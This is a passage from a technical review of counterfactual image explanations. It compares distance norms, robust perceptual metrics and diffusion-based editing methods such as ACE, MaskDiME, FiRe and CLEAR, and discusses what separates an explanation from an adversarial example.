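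Springer and colleagues' transfer tests give some idea of how often such suggestions would hold up. They computed perturbations on networks of varying robustness and applied them to ordinary networks. Perturbations aimed at a particular label hardly ever worked when computed on an ordinary network, but worked far more often when computed on a slightly robust one. For perturbations that only had to cause some error, the advantage was small and disappeared as the source network became more robust. Strongly robust models produce the perturbations that are easiest to read, but they may be worse guides to an ordinary classifier than slightly robust models.

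## Comparisons of distance measures

Even on a robust model, what a perturbation shows depends on how the search measures distance. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, tested this by keeping one ImageNet classifier fixed and changing the norm. The classifier was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training on L2 perturbations, followed by a short round on L1 and L-infinity ones. Like Augustin and colleagues, they searched within a budget $\varepsilon$ for the image with the highest probability $\hat p$ of the target label $t$:

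$$\max_{x'} \; \log \hat p(t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

The classifier had mislabelled a test image of a dung beetle, and the target was the correct label. The L1 search changed scattered single pixels to extreme, unnatural colours. The L2 search changed both the background and the beetle. The L1.5 search, which uses the norm $\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^{1.5}\right)^{2/3}$, mostly changed the beetle.

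The formula for linear classifiers explains much of this. It raises each weight to the power $1/(p-1)$, which is 1 for L2 and 2 for L1.5. Suppose that 1,000 colour values on an animal each have a weight of 1, and 9,000 in the background each have a weight of 0.2. Under L2, each background value moves a fifth as far as one on the animal, but there are nine times as many, so 64% of the total change falls on the background. Under L1.5, each background value moves a twenty-fifth as far, and the background's share drops to 26%. L1 pushes the values with the largest weights to the ends of their range, which explains the extreme colours.

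### A search that can use L1.5

Projected gradient descent has to return the image to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step leaves it. Efficient ways to find that point exist for L1, L2 and L-infinity, but not for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe method, which never leaves the budget. At each step it treats the classifier as linear, finds the best image $s^k$ anywhere within the budget, and moves part of the way towards it:

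$$x^{k+1} = (1 - \gamma_k)\,x^k + \gamma_k\, s^k.$$

Any mixture of two images within the budget is also within it, so no correction is necessary. The best image has a simple form. If $w_i$ is the slope for value $i$ and $m_i$ is how far that value can move before it reaches 0 or 1, the change is

$$\delta_i = \operatorname{sign}(w_i)\, \min\left\{ m_i,\; \left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)} \right\},$$

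with $\mu$ chosen so that the change uses up the budget. This is the linear formula with a cap on each value. Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks left out the cap and clipped the image afterwards, which gave consistently, though only slightly, worse results.

The remaining choice is the step size $\gamma_k$, which Boreiko and colleagues shrink over time, and further when progress stalls. With 75 steps, this schedule reached a higher target probability than every fixed schedule they tried. They used the resulting method for L1.5 and an adaptive form of projected gradient descent for L1 and L2. Both methods work under L2 and reached nearly the same probabilities there, so the choice of optimiser probably doesn't explain the differences between the norms.

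The budgets are harder to compare. They were 400 for L1, 50 for L1.5 and 12 for L2, chosen because the results looked good on most images. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, spreading the change evenly lets every colour value move by 0.3% of its range under L1, 1.8% under L1.5 and 3.1% under L2. But if the change is concentrated on as few values as possible, L1 allows the most, letting 400 values move across their full range, compared with 353 for L1.5 and 144 for L2. No set of budgets would make the three norms equally permissive. When one image was changed from Samoyed to Pomeranian, the L1 version reached a confidence of only 33%, while the L1.5 and L2 versions reached 94% and 99%. L1's poor results may therefore be partly due to a tight budget.

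### Image quality, location and the participants' answers

Boreiko and colleagues compared realism using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of a network's activations on the changed images are from those on real images. Lower scores are better. A search that hardly changes a photograph would get a very low FID, so they averaged two scores, one for searches starting from ordinary test photographs and one for searches starting from unusual images that need a substantial change to resemble the target class. On the main classifier, the averages were 22.6 for L1, 14.8 for L1.5 and 15.5 for L2.

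The lead of L1.5 over L2 depends on how the classifier was trained:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | FID with L1.5 | FID with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.8 | 40.1 |
| On L2 perturbations | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| On L-infinity perturbations | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| On L2, then on L1 and L-infinity (the main classifier) | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| On L-infinity, then on L1 and L-infinity | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| On L2, then on L1 | 16.3 | 19.0 |

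Among the robust models, L1.5 did better when training had included L1 perturbations, and L2 did better when it had not. Which distance gives the best-looking results seems to depend partly on which changes the classifier was trained to resist. Training matters more than the choice between these two norms, since on the ordinary network the L1.5 search reached high confidence without adding anything recognisable.

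Boreiko and colleagues then measured where the changes fell, using 2,048 photographs in which the outline of a single object was known. They took the pixels that made up 95% of the change and divided their overlap with the object by the total area the two covered. The result was 0.05 for L1, 0.35 for L2 and only slightly higher, 0.38, for L1.5. L1 scored low because its changes, though mostly on the object, covered too little of it. Under L2, 57% of the total change fell on the object, and the average distance from it was 14.4 pixels. The test assumes that the classifier relies on the object, but in the same paper Boreiko and colleagues found classifiers that relied on watermarks.

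They also asked 18 volunteers, all machine-learning researchers who did not work on such explanations, to judge the three versions of 94 images. For each statement, participants could choose any number of the versions, including none.

| Statement | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| It introduces meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
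| The changes are subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

L1.5 beat L2 on realism (p = 0.02) and more clearly on subtlety (p = 0.00005), while the difference on meaningful features could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The statistical test assumes that all answers are independent, but each participant judged many images, so the evidence on realism is weaker than its p-value suggests. Participants called images from even the best norm realistic less than 40% of the time. They were not asked what they had learned about the classifier.

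L1.5 isn't the best choice for every kind of image. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that an earlier study of retinal photographs got the most realistic results with L4, which spreads changes even more evenly than L2. In the animal example, L4 would put 84% of the change on the background. However, some of the "healthy" images made with L4 covered the signs of disease with artificial-looking blood vessels. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts an edit as successful only if it flips the label and stays within a set distance. It repeats the evaluation with several distances, because the right balance between changing few pixels and changing them slightly can depend on the type of image.

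### Distances in a network's activations

All these norms compare images pixel by pixel. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change under any of them, even though it looks the same. An alternative is to pass both images through a neural network and compare its internal activations. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, one such distance is

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{1 - \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)},$$

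where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. LPIPS, the best-known distance of this kind, compares activations at several layers.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested how well such distances match human judgement. People had looked at a reference image and two variants and chosen the variant more similar to the reference. The distance from an ordinary version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, led to the same choice in 87.2% of cases. An attack that changed each colour value in the reference image by at most 4/255, in a way chosen to mislead the model, cut agreement to 0.0%. An adversarially trained version agreed with people in 92.3% of cases without an attack and 81.9% with one. On a second set of comparisons, based on small distorted image patches,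 the adversarially trained version was again better without an attack (74.1% against 68.2%), but an attack cut its agreement to 26.8%.

An ordinary network can also have similar activations for two images that look nothing alike. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it until its activations matched those of a photograph. With the robust network, the result resembled the photograph, but with the ordinary one it was noise.

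This is a serious problem for a counterfactual search, especially if the distance comes from the last layer of the classifier under study. In the earlier example, an ordinary classifier gives a broad feature A a weight of 1 and a fragile feature B a weight of 10, and its margin for some input is 2. If the distance is the change in that margin, lowering A by 2 and lowering B by 0.2 both reach the boundary at a distance of 2, although only the first change is easy to see. Comparing several layers, as Elliott, Law and Russell do in their penalty on activations, includes more information in the distance, but an ordinary network's earlier layers also respond to fragile patterns.

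### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network to measure distance while explaining an ordinary one. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), makes its edits through a generator $g$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The distance comes from five stages of a robust ResNet-50, from the first layer to the last block. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the squared distance is

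$$\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, \|J_k(x)\,\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $J_k$ gives the response of each activation in stage $k$ to each pixel, and $N_k$ is the number of activations, so that large layers don't dominate.

The method searches for a whole path of images from the original to the counterfactual. With latent codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ and activations $h_k$, the energy of the path is

$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, \big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2.$$

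Squaring the steps favours paths that are short and even. A change of 10 units in one step adds 100 to the sum of squares, while ten steps of 1 unit add 10. A path that minimises this sum, called the energy, is a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface.

To turn a cat into a dog, the first phase takes any real photograph of a dog as the end of the path. It keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the images in between for 200 steps to lower the energy. The second phase lets the end move as well, and for 300 steps minimises

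$$E + \lambda \cdot \ell\big(f(g(z_T)),\, t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the target label. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At each of these intervals the method also looks along the path for the image nearest the original that already has the target label, makes it the new end, and fills in the shortened path. The end thus moves gradually from the dog photograph towards the cat.

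Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four methods that use the same generator but other distances. REVISE penalises the change in pixels, and VSGD follows the classifier's gradient with no distance at all. The other two, RSGD and RSGD-C, come from Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, who designed them for tables of data. They adjust each step for the distortion that the generator introduces, measured in pixels for RSGD and in the explained classifier's last layer for RSGD-C. These were the results on photographs of animals:

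| Method | Distance in the search | Pixel L2 | Distance in a robust network | FID in a robust network | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixels | 0.73 | 2.70 | 50.1 | 98% |
| VSGD | None | 1.49 | 2.90 | 46.7 | 92% |
| RSGD | Pixels, through the generator | 1.32 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | Classifier's last layer | 1.45 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 94% |
| PCG | Robust network's layers | 1.14 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 95% |

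REVISE scores best on pixel L2 distance, which it was designed to keep small, while PCG scores best by a wide margin when distance is measured with a robust network. The scoring network was different from the one used in the search, but both were adversarially trained. PCG's lead doesn't depend entirely on this similarity, since PCG also had the best FID and LPIPS scores, which were computed with ordinary networks. Zaher and colleagues did not ask people to judge the images.

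The methods compared also differ in more than their distance measure. PCG starts from a real photograph of the target class and works back towards the original, whereas the other methods start from the original and follow the classifier's gradient. Zaher and colleagues varied the distance alone for paths between two fixed photographs. Pixel distances gave incoherent blends as intermediate images. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave better images, though they still faded and jumped, and only the robust network gave smooth transitions. This supports using the robust distance to move between two real images, but does not show how much it contributes when the search must also change the classifier's label.

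### Whether a better distance can be enough

Browne and Swift argue that no distance can separate explanations from adversarial examples. They say the factors that matter to people are scattered across the pixels, so neither a sparse change nor a dense one will isolate them. A useful counterfactual would have to use terms people understand, such as saying that the label would have been "car" if a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Zaher and colleagues disagree and argue that a search with a robust distance can produce valid explanations "when guided appropriately".

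Zaher and colleagues write that their distance assigns large distances to changes along the fragile directions that robust training suppresses, but their formula implies the reverse. It measures how much the robust network's activations change, and robust training makes them respond less to fragile patterns. In the earlier example, the robust classifier's weights for A and B were 0.38 and 0.09. Lowering A by 2 changes the robust classifier's margin by 0.76, while lowering B by 0.2 changes it by only 0.018. Either change takes the ordinary classifier to its boundary, but the change to B is about 42 times smaller under the robust distance. Any distance that matches human perception must rate an invisible change as tiny, so the nearest image with another label may still be an adversarial example.

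The rest of the procedure probably keeps PCG away from such images, namely the generator, the real photograph at the start and the limited number of steps. One test by Zaher and colleagues supports this. They held $\lambda$ at 0.0001 and compared the results with the usual schedule, on images that kept the target label under every setting. The average change, measured by a robust version of LPIPS, was 0.03 with the fixed weight and 0.13 with the usual schedule. Much nearer images with the target label therefore existed, and PCG normally stops before reaching them. However, the fixed weight kept the target label for only 37% of all images, compared with 95% for the usual schedule.

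Freiesleben's distinction avoids much of this dispute because it depends partly on the true label, which isn't part of any distance between two images. If PCG turns a cat into something that anyone would call a dog, the result isn't adversarial, whichever distance the search used, though it may still be a poor explanation.

The edit also reflects what the robust network and the generator have learned. A cat edited into a convincing dog gets new ears, a new muzzle and new fur, along with any fine texture the generator gives to dogs. The ordinary classifier may have responded only to the texture. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the more visible ears and muzzle changed the classifier's prediction.

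*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares three searches that each turned a handwritten 9 into a 7 for one simple classifier. The classifier was very confident that all three results were 7s, but the images looked very different, and the most convincing 7 came from a search that used a separate generator. Flipping the label therefore can't show which image best reflects the classifier.

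Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it is close to real examples of the target class, and faithful if it is close to what the classifier has learned about that class. To sample what the classifier has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with some noise, to raise the target class's score. On a set of housing data, the search with a generator gave the most plausible counterfactuals for a group of ordinary networks, at an average distance of 0.58 from real examples. Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, which keeps the change typical of the classifier's samples, was much less plausible, at 1.94, but more faithful, at a distance of 3.69 from those samples compared with 3.96 for the generator search. For networks that had also learned to model the inputs, the two methods were almost equally faithful (1.40 and 1.39) and almost equally plausible.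 A realistic edit is thus a better guide to a classifier that has learned what realistic inputs look like. But measuring plausibility and faithfulness also requires a distance, and Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose one for each type of data.

Most of the scores in these comparisons (FID, LPIPS, overlap with the object and the volunteers' ratings) would stay the same if a different classifier had produced the same images. The flip rate does depend on the classifier, but it only measures whether the edit as a whole was enough to change the prediction. To find out whether the ears mattered, one would have to restore the cat's ears, leave the rest of the dog in place, and run the classifier again.

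## Keeping the edited image realistic

Under any distance measure that resembles human perception, the nearest image with a different label may be an adversarial example, so most current methods also restrict the search to images that look like photographs. The resulting edits usually show something a person can recognise. But a second network generally imposes this restriction, so the edit depends on what that network has learned as well as on the classifier.

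### From valid pixels to images a generator can draw

Keeping every pixel value within its range excludes neither television static nor faint adversarial noise. A stricter restriction requires the image to be typical of the target label. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, write the search as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = t \ \text{ and } \ q_t(x') \ge \varepsilon,$$

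where $q_t$ is the probability density of real inputs with label $t$. This would deal with the unused fourth box on the loan form. Every applicant has left it at 0, so a form with 0.1 in it has a density of zero, and the search has to change debt or arrears instead. For photographs, though, nobody knows $q_t$.

An image generator can stand in for it. If $g$ turns a latent code $z$ into an image, the search can adjust the code instead of the pixels:

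$$\min_z \; L\big(f(g(z)), t\big) + \lambda \, d\big(g(z), x\big).$$

REVISE searches only among images that its generator can draw. The generator is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. This restriction is meant to keep the edited image realistic, but it is also the method's main weakness. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking in the Mirror* that counterfactuals from such pretrained generators can drift away from the input image. If the generator can't rebuild the original photograph exactly, some of the difference between the photograph and the edited image is rebuilding error unrelated to the classifier.

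Diffeomorphic counterfactuals avoid this error with an invertible generator, which has exactly one code for every image. Such a generator can also produce adversarial noise, so something else has to steer the search away from it. Let $J$ hold the response of each pixel to each number in the code. A gradient step in the code then changes the image in proportion to

$$J J^{\top} \nabla_x f.$$

In the earlier example, the broad feature A has a standard deviation of 1 and the fragile feature B has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary classifier weights them 1 and 10, so a gradient step in pixels moves B ten times as far as A. If a one-unit change in the generator's code changes A by 1 or B by 0.1, then taking the gradient step in the code reduces B's movement relative to A's by a factor of 100, and A moves ten times as far as B.

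The edit is faithful in the sense that each feature now accounts for half of the change in the score, which matches its share of the classifier's evidence. But a person looking at the edit would see only the change in A and would probably take A for the whole explanation.

### Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use one as a filter in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, first adds some noise $\epsilon$ to the current image $x'$:

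$$x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_\tau}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_\tau$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level $\tau$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise, which gives a filtered image $F_\tau(x')$. ACE shows the classifier this filtered image and minimises

$$L\big(F_\tau(x'), t\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x),$$

where $d$ is the L1 or L2 distance. The optimiser is projected gradient descent with no limit on the size of the change, run for 50 steps. At each step, the gradient passes from the classifier back through all the denoising steps and the added noise to $x'$.

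Faint adversarial patterns seldom survive the filter, so they no longer help to lower the loss. If a feature is normally distributed with variance $s^2$, ideal denoising keeps on average a fraction

$$\frac{\bar\alpha\, s^2}{\bar\alpha\, s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha}$$

of any change to it. With $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, that is 90% of a change to A but only 8% of a change to B. The classifier's weights of 1 and 10 become 0.9 and 0.83 when measured through the filter, so the search no longer has a reason to prefer B.

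The noise level has to stay low, because denoising a heavily noised photograph would produce a different face. Jeanneret and his co-authors used 5 of 50 denoising steps on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "young". Even so, the filter can change a person's hair during a search meant to change the smile.

ACE therefore has a second stage that undoes unnecessary changes. It compares the first stage's result with the original photograph, marks the regions that differ most, and widens them slightly to form a mask. Then it adds noise to the result and denoises it again. Before each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy version of the original. This blends the edit into the photograph and preserves the rest. On CelebA's "smiling" attribute, the second stage reduced the average number of facial attributes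 that changed from 3.48 to 2.94, while the flip rate stayed at 99.8% to 99.9%.

The L1 version makes smaller, more local edits, and the L2 version makes broader ones. The better choice seems to depend on the label, since a smile occupies a small part of the face and age shows all over it. For ImageNet edits between zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), the L1 version flipped 47% of the labels and the L2 version flipped 81%. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that the classifier also uses the animal's surroundings.

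### What the methods of 2026 change

A classifier trained only on clean photographs gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. DiME, an earlier method, dealt with this by fully denoising the image at every step of the edit, which is slow. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the clean image in one step, by subtracting the noise that the diffusion model predicts. It also confines the edit with two masks, recomputed at every step from the classifier's gradient. For a smile, the larger mask covers the 5% of pixels with the steepest gradient, plus a small margin, and limits changes to the noisy image. The smaller mask covers the half or quarter of those pixels with the steepest gradient and limits changes to the clean estimate.

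The masks make the edited images much more realistic. On CelebA, the method flipped every label with or without them, but the FID, which is lower for more realistic images, was 15.9 without masks and 0.7 with them.

In FiRe, Zeng and colleagues keep the image at a single noise level and refine it up to 15 times. After each refinement, a second network, trained for this task, predicts the clean image. Once a region is added to the noisy image's mask, it stays there so that a half-finished smile isn't erased. The search stops when the target label's probability reaches 0.85. Without this rule, the flip rate was the same, 99.9%, but the average number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42. With two labels, the decision boundary is at a probability of 0.5, so even edits stopped at 0.85 change the image somewhat more than is needed to flip the label.

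Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, edit a VAE's latent code instead of the pixels. Their generator is a flow model, which gives a direction $v$ in which the code should move to become a realistic image. The classifier supplies another direction, $u$, towards the target label. When the two point in partly opposite directions, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it, and weakens only the parallel part:

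$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1 - \beta)\, u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\left(\frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5},\, 1\right).$$

For example, if the cosine is −0.3, $\beta$ is 0.6 and CLEAR keeps 40% of the opposing part. In practice it kept 83% to 89% on average, so most conflicts were mild. Finally, CLEAR copies every pixel outside the mask from the original photograph, which removes the VAE's reconstruction errors there.

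MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR all follow ACE's test procedure, with the same classifier and the same photographs, so their scores are comparable. The procedure includes these measures:

- **Flip rate** is the share of edited images that receive the target label.
- **Face similarity** compares the two images in a face-recognition network, where 1 means identical.
- **Attributes changed** is the average number of facial attributes that differ between the two images, according to a separate network.
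- **Correlation difference** is low if the attributes change together in the way they vary together in the data.
- **Split FID** compares edits of one half of the photographs with the untouched other half. Ordinary FID compares edits with their own originals, so unchanged pixels improve the score.

The table gives the results for "smiling" on CelebA-HQ, a version of the collection with larger images.

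| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 27.7 |
| ACE, L1 | at least 95% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 20.2 |
| ACE, L2 | at least 95% | 0.84 | 1.87 | 2.21 | 22.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 18.1 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 17.4 |

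The three newer methods are close to each other and somewhat ahead of ACE. Their differences in split FID are probably too small to matter, since part of the score comes from the two halves showing different people, and that part would remain even if a method changed nothing. Not all the flip rates are reliable either. For the L2 version of ACE on CelebA's age attribute, Jeanneret and colleagues report 99.35%, while Guo and colleagues list 77.5% with identical image-quality scores.

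On ImageNet, the newer methods made a bigger difference. For zebras and sorrels, MaskDiME flipped 99.7% of the labels and CLEAR flipped 99.9%. Their split FIDs were 39.7 and 31.3, compared with 98.4 for the better version of ACE. On ImageNet, CLEAR also started its mask from the 30% of pixels rated most important for the target label, instead of 5%.

CounterFlow works quite differently, and its results are not comparable with these. Sevellec and colleagues train a flow model to carry an image of one class directly to another class, without adding noise first. They pair each training image with a similar image of the target class, and teach the model to move from one to the other:

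$$\big\|v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2 + \lambda\, t \; L\big(f(x_{t+\delta}),\, y_1\big).$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the paired images, $x_t$ is a blend of the two, $x_{t+\delta}$ is the image one small step further along, and $y_1$ is the target label. Training uses the classifier in the second term and to assign images to classes. After training, the flow model needs only the original label from the classifier to make an explanation. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, CounterFlow reached the target label every time. With random training pairs, it still did so 99.9% of the time, but the edited images stayed less close to the original class.

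C-VCE, the concept-based method of Oueslati and colleagues, puts a layer of named attributes inside the diffusion model. The user switches an attribute, for example "smiling", from 0 to 1, and the model redraws the image within a mask while keeping everything outside it close to the original. C-VCE flipped the label slightly less often than L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method (97.9% against 99.8%), but its edits were 31% smaller in L1 distance. Because the attribute layer and the generator are trained together, the edits may reflect the features that layer uses to recognise attributes more than those used by the separate classifier that checks whether the label flipped.

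### Does the edit show the classifier's features or the generator's?

A generator tends to draw features together if they occur together in its training data, regardless of which ones the classifier uses. The cat that gets a dog's ears and muzzle is one example. When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to make a woman's face male, it removed the make-up but kept the long hair, because some men in the data have long hair. They attribute these edits to correlations in the training data. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier uses make-up to decide whether a face is male, which may or may not be true.

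Changing extra attributes worsens one of the usual measures, the count of attributes changed, but improves another, the correlation difference, if the extra changes are ones that normally accompany a smile. DiME, which has no mask, has the worst count in the table and the best correlation difference. The correlation difference makes sense for someone who wants a natural photograph, but an extra change, however natural it looks, misleads anyone trying to learn what the classifier relies on.

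CounterFlow makes it unusually easy to see what the generator contributes, because researchers can run the classifier at each point along the path from the original image to the edited one. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the label flips early, and they conclude that most of the path "makes the class change plausible rather than induces it". If so, most of the change a person sees in the finished image was not needed to flip the label. Stopping at the first flip would avoid this extra change, but might leave an image that nobody can interpret.

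The opposite error occurs when the classifier relies on something that the generator can't or doesn't draw. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that hardly ever occurs in CelebA. L-DVCE added beards with visible artefacts and flipped the label for 74.8% of the images. C-VCE left the faces mostly unchanged and flipped 1.3%. They count this in C-VCE's favour because it stays consistent with the data. But C-VCE explains the classifier less well, because its realistic edits hide the classifier's frequent response to a beard on a woman's face, which L-DVCE's crude edits reveal.

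Fine detail presents a similar problem. ACE adds and removes noise to get rid of high-frequency patterns, but the relabelling experiments and Zhang and colleagues' filtering tests suggest that ordinary networks use such patterns on normal photographs. If a classifier recognised a hospital's X-rays by faint traces of image compression, the filter would remove the shortcut an investigator was looking for. Larger shortcuts are easier to find if they occur in the generator's training data. After training on chest X-rays that included pacemakers, FiRe could remove a pacemaker from an image and flip the label every time.

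In CLEAR's experiments, Zeng and colleagues removed the entire part of the classifier's push that opposed the generator, and the flip rate fell from 99.6% to 95.6%. For about one image in 25, the search seems to have needed a change that the generator opposed. They regard such conflicts as something to reduce, because keeping the opposing part in full made the images less realistic. But the conflicts could also show an investigator where the classifier responds to something that realistic images don't contain.

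Realism also doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right about the edited image. Searches can find on-manifold adversarial examples, which are realistic images that the classifier mislabels. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that ACE's edits towards "smiling" often gave people higher cheekbones and redder cheeks. They then photographed someone with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling. Although no generator had edited the photographs, the classifier labelled the person "smiling", and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence.

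### Making the edit more faithful to the classifier

The cheekbone test is also a good answer to the objection about generators, because the hypothesis came from the edits but was tested on real photographs, without the diffusion model. In another test, the edits suggested that frowning pushes the classifier towards "old", and one person's label did change from "young" to "old" when they frowned. These are single cases, so they don't show how often the classifier makes such mistakes. But the procedure takes little effort and could be repeated with many people. It also separates the effect of the make-up from that of the cheekbones, which an edit that changes both at once can't do.

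Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, try to rely more on the classifier itself when searching for edits. They object to methods that produce readable edits by using gradients from a separate robust model, because viewers may attribute that model's knowledge to the classifier. Their method, ECED, first uses an attribution map to find the regions that matter most for the original label. It then sets the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else and uses a diffusion model to redraw only those regions.

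Removing part of the gradient doesn't stop the search from making progress. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ is the part inside the mask, then

$$u \cdot v = \|v\|^2,$$

which is positive unless the gradient is zero throughout the mask. A small enough step against $v$ therefore still lowers the loss, though by less than an equal step against $u$. In the same way, allowing only the loan applicant's debt to change raised the L2 distance from 2 to 2.5. The result says nothing about whether the mask is in the right place. If the attribution map misses a watermark in the corner, the edit can't reveal it, and the search will find some other way to flip the label. MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR have the same weakness, since their masks also come from the classifier's gradients or activations. Guo and colleagues warn that these gradients can be noisy on ImageNet and put the mask in the wrong place.

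Chowdhury and colleagues go further and let the classifier decide where the counterfactual lies before any generator draws it. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works with the features $z$ in the classifier's last layer before the scores. The boundary between two labels is flat there, so the nearest point on it follows from the formula for linear classifiers. With $w$ and $b$ for the differences between the two labels' weights and constants, they consider the points

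$$z_k = z - 2k\, \frac{w \cdot z + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the point lies on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it is the original point reflected across the boundary, with the two labels' probabilities swapped. A generator learns to draw an image for each point, and the classifier must give that image the same probabilities as the point. The resulting sequence of images shows the change building up as the label flips.

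This ties the edit to the classifier's own boundary but doesn't fully determine the image. Many images can produce the same features in the last layer, and the generator makes one that looks real. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the generator to stay close to the original pixels, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. Evidently, a generator can learn to produce adversarial examples if its training rewards small changes. They replaced that requirement with one that keeps the distances between images roughly in proportion to the distances between their features.

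All these methods improve on a generator that edits images without using the classifier. But Guo and colleagues point out that there are generally no correct answers to compare the edits with, and image quality can't replace them. As Altmeyer and colleagues showed with three very different sevens, several edits can receive equal confidence from a classifier, and the most realistic one need not be the most faithful.

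### When is a changed image an explanation?

These technical choices reflect a disagreement about what distinguishes a counterfactual from an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues treated a counterfactual as a possible world, a way things could have been. They doubted that a photograph with adversarial noise qualifies, because it doesn't come from the space of real images. Requiring edited images to lie near the data manifold is a practical version of this test.

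Browne and Swift find the test unsatisfying because doctored pictures are common and an attacker can place an adversarial image in the real world, so it is odd to call such images impossible. They argue that "there can be no explanation without semantics", meaning that an edit explains a decision only if it changes something meaningful to people. The reason it reveals needn't be a good one. If changing an applicant's race reverses a hiring decision, that explains the decision and is also grounds for rejecting it.

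Under Freiesleben's distinction by correct label, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. The three criteria give different answers in cases like these:

| Changed image and its new label | Possible worlds | Semantic content | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat with faint noise, "dog" | Not an explanation | Not an explanation | Adversarial |
| A woman with a pasted-on beard, "beard" | Depends on what counts as possible | Explanation | Not adversarial |
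| An unsmiling face with raised cheekbones, "smiling" | Explanation | Explanation | Adversarial |
| A realistic cat with an unnoticeable change in its fur, "dog" | Explanation | Not an explanation | Adversarial |

An image can be possible without being typical of the data. Women with beards exist, for example, but a generator trained on CelebA doesn't produce them. A method that keeps edited images close to the data manifold is therefore stricter than Wachter and colleagues' argument requires, and it may exclude the unusual cases that reveal most about a classifier.

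Freiesleben's criterion is compatible with either of the others, because a misclassified image can still serve as an explanation. The classifier mislabels the image with raised cheekbones, but that mistake is a useful clue to how it recognises smiles. It matters whether the label is correct when deciding if the classifier has a fault, but much less when deciding if the edit is informative.

The choice between realism and meaning is partly a matter of definition, but it also has testable consequences. Researchers could train a classifier to rely on a known feature, show people edits that flip its label, and ask them to predict how it will label new images. Some edits would be realistic but change nothing that people can name, while others would change something obvious in an unrealistic way. If Browne and Swift are right, the obvious edits should improve these predictions and the realistic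 ones should not. If realism is what matters, the reverse should hold. Adding edits that people would label differently from the classifier would show whether misclassification affects what participants learn.

Whether an edit is meaningful might vary with the participants. Browne and Swift say that whether part of a network means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it corresponds to the concept, so meaning comes in degrees. It also depends on what the viewer knows. A slight change in the texture of a skin lesion may mean a great deal to a dermatologist but nothing to a patient, so the edit could be an explanation for only one of them.
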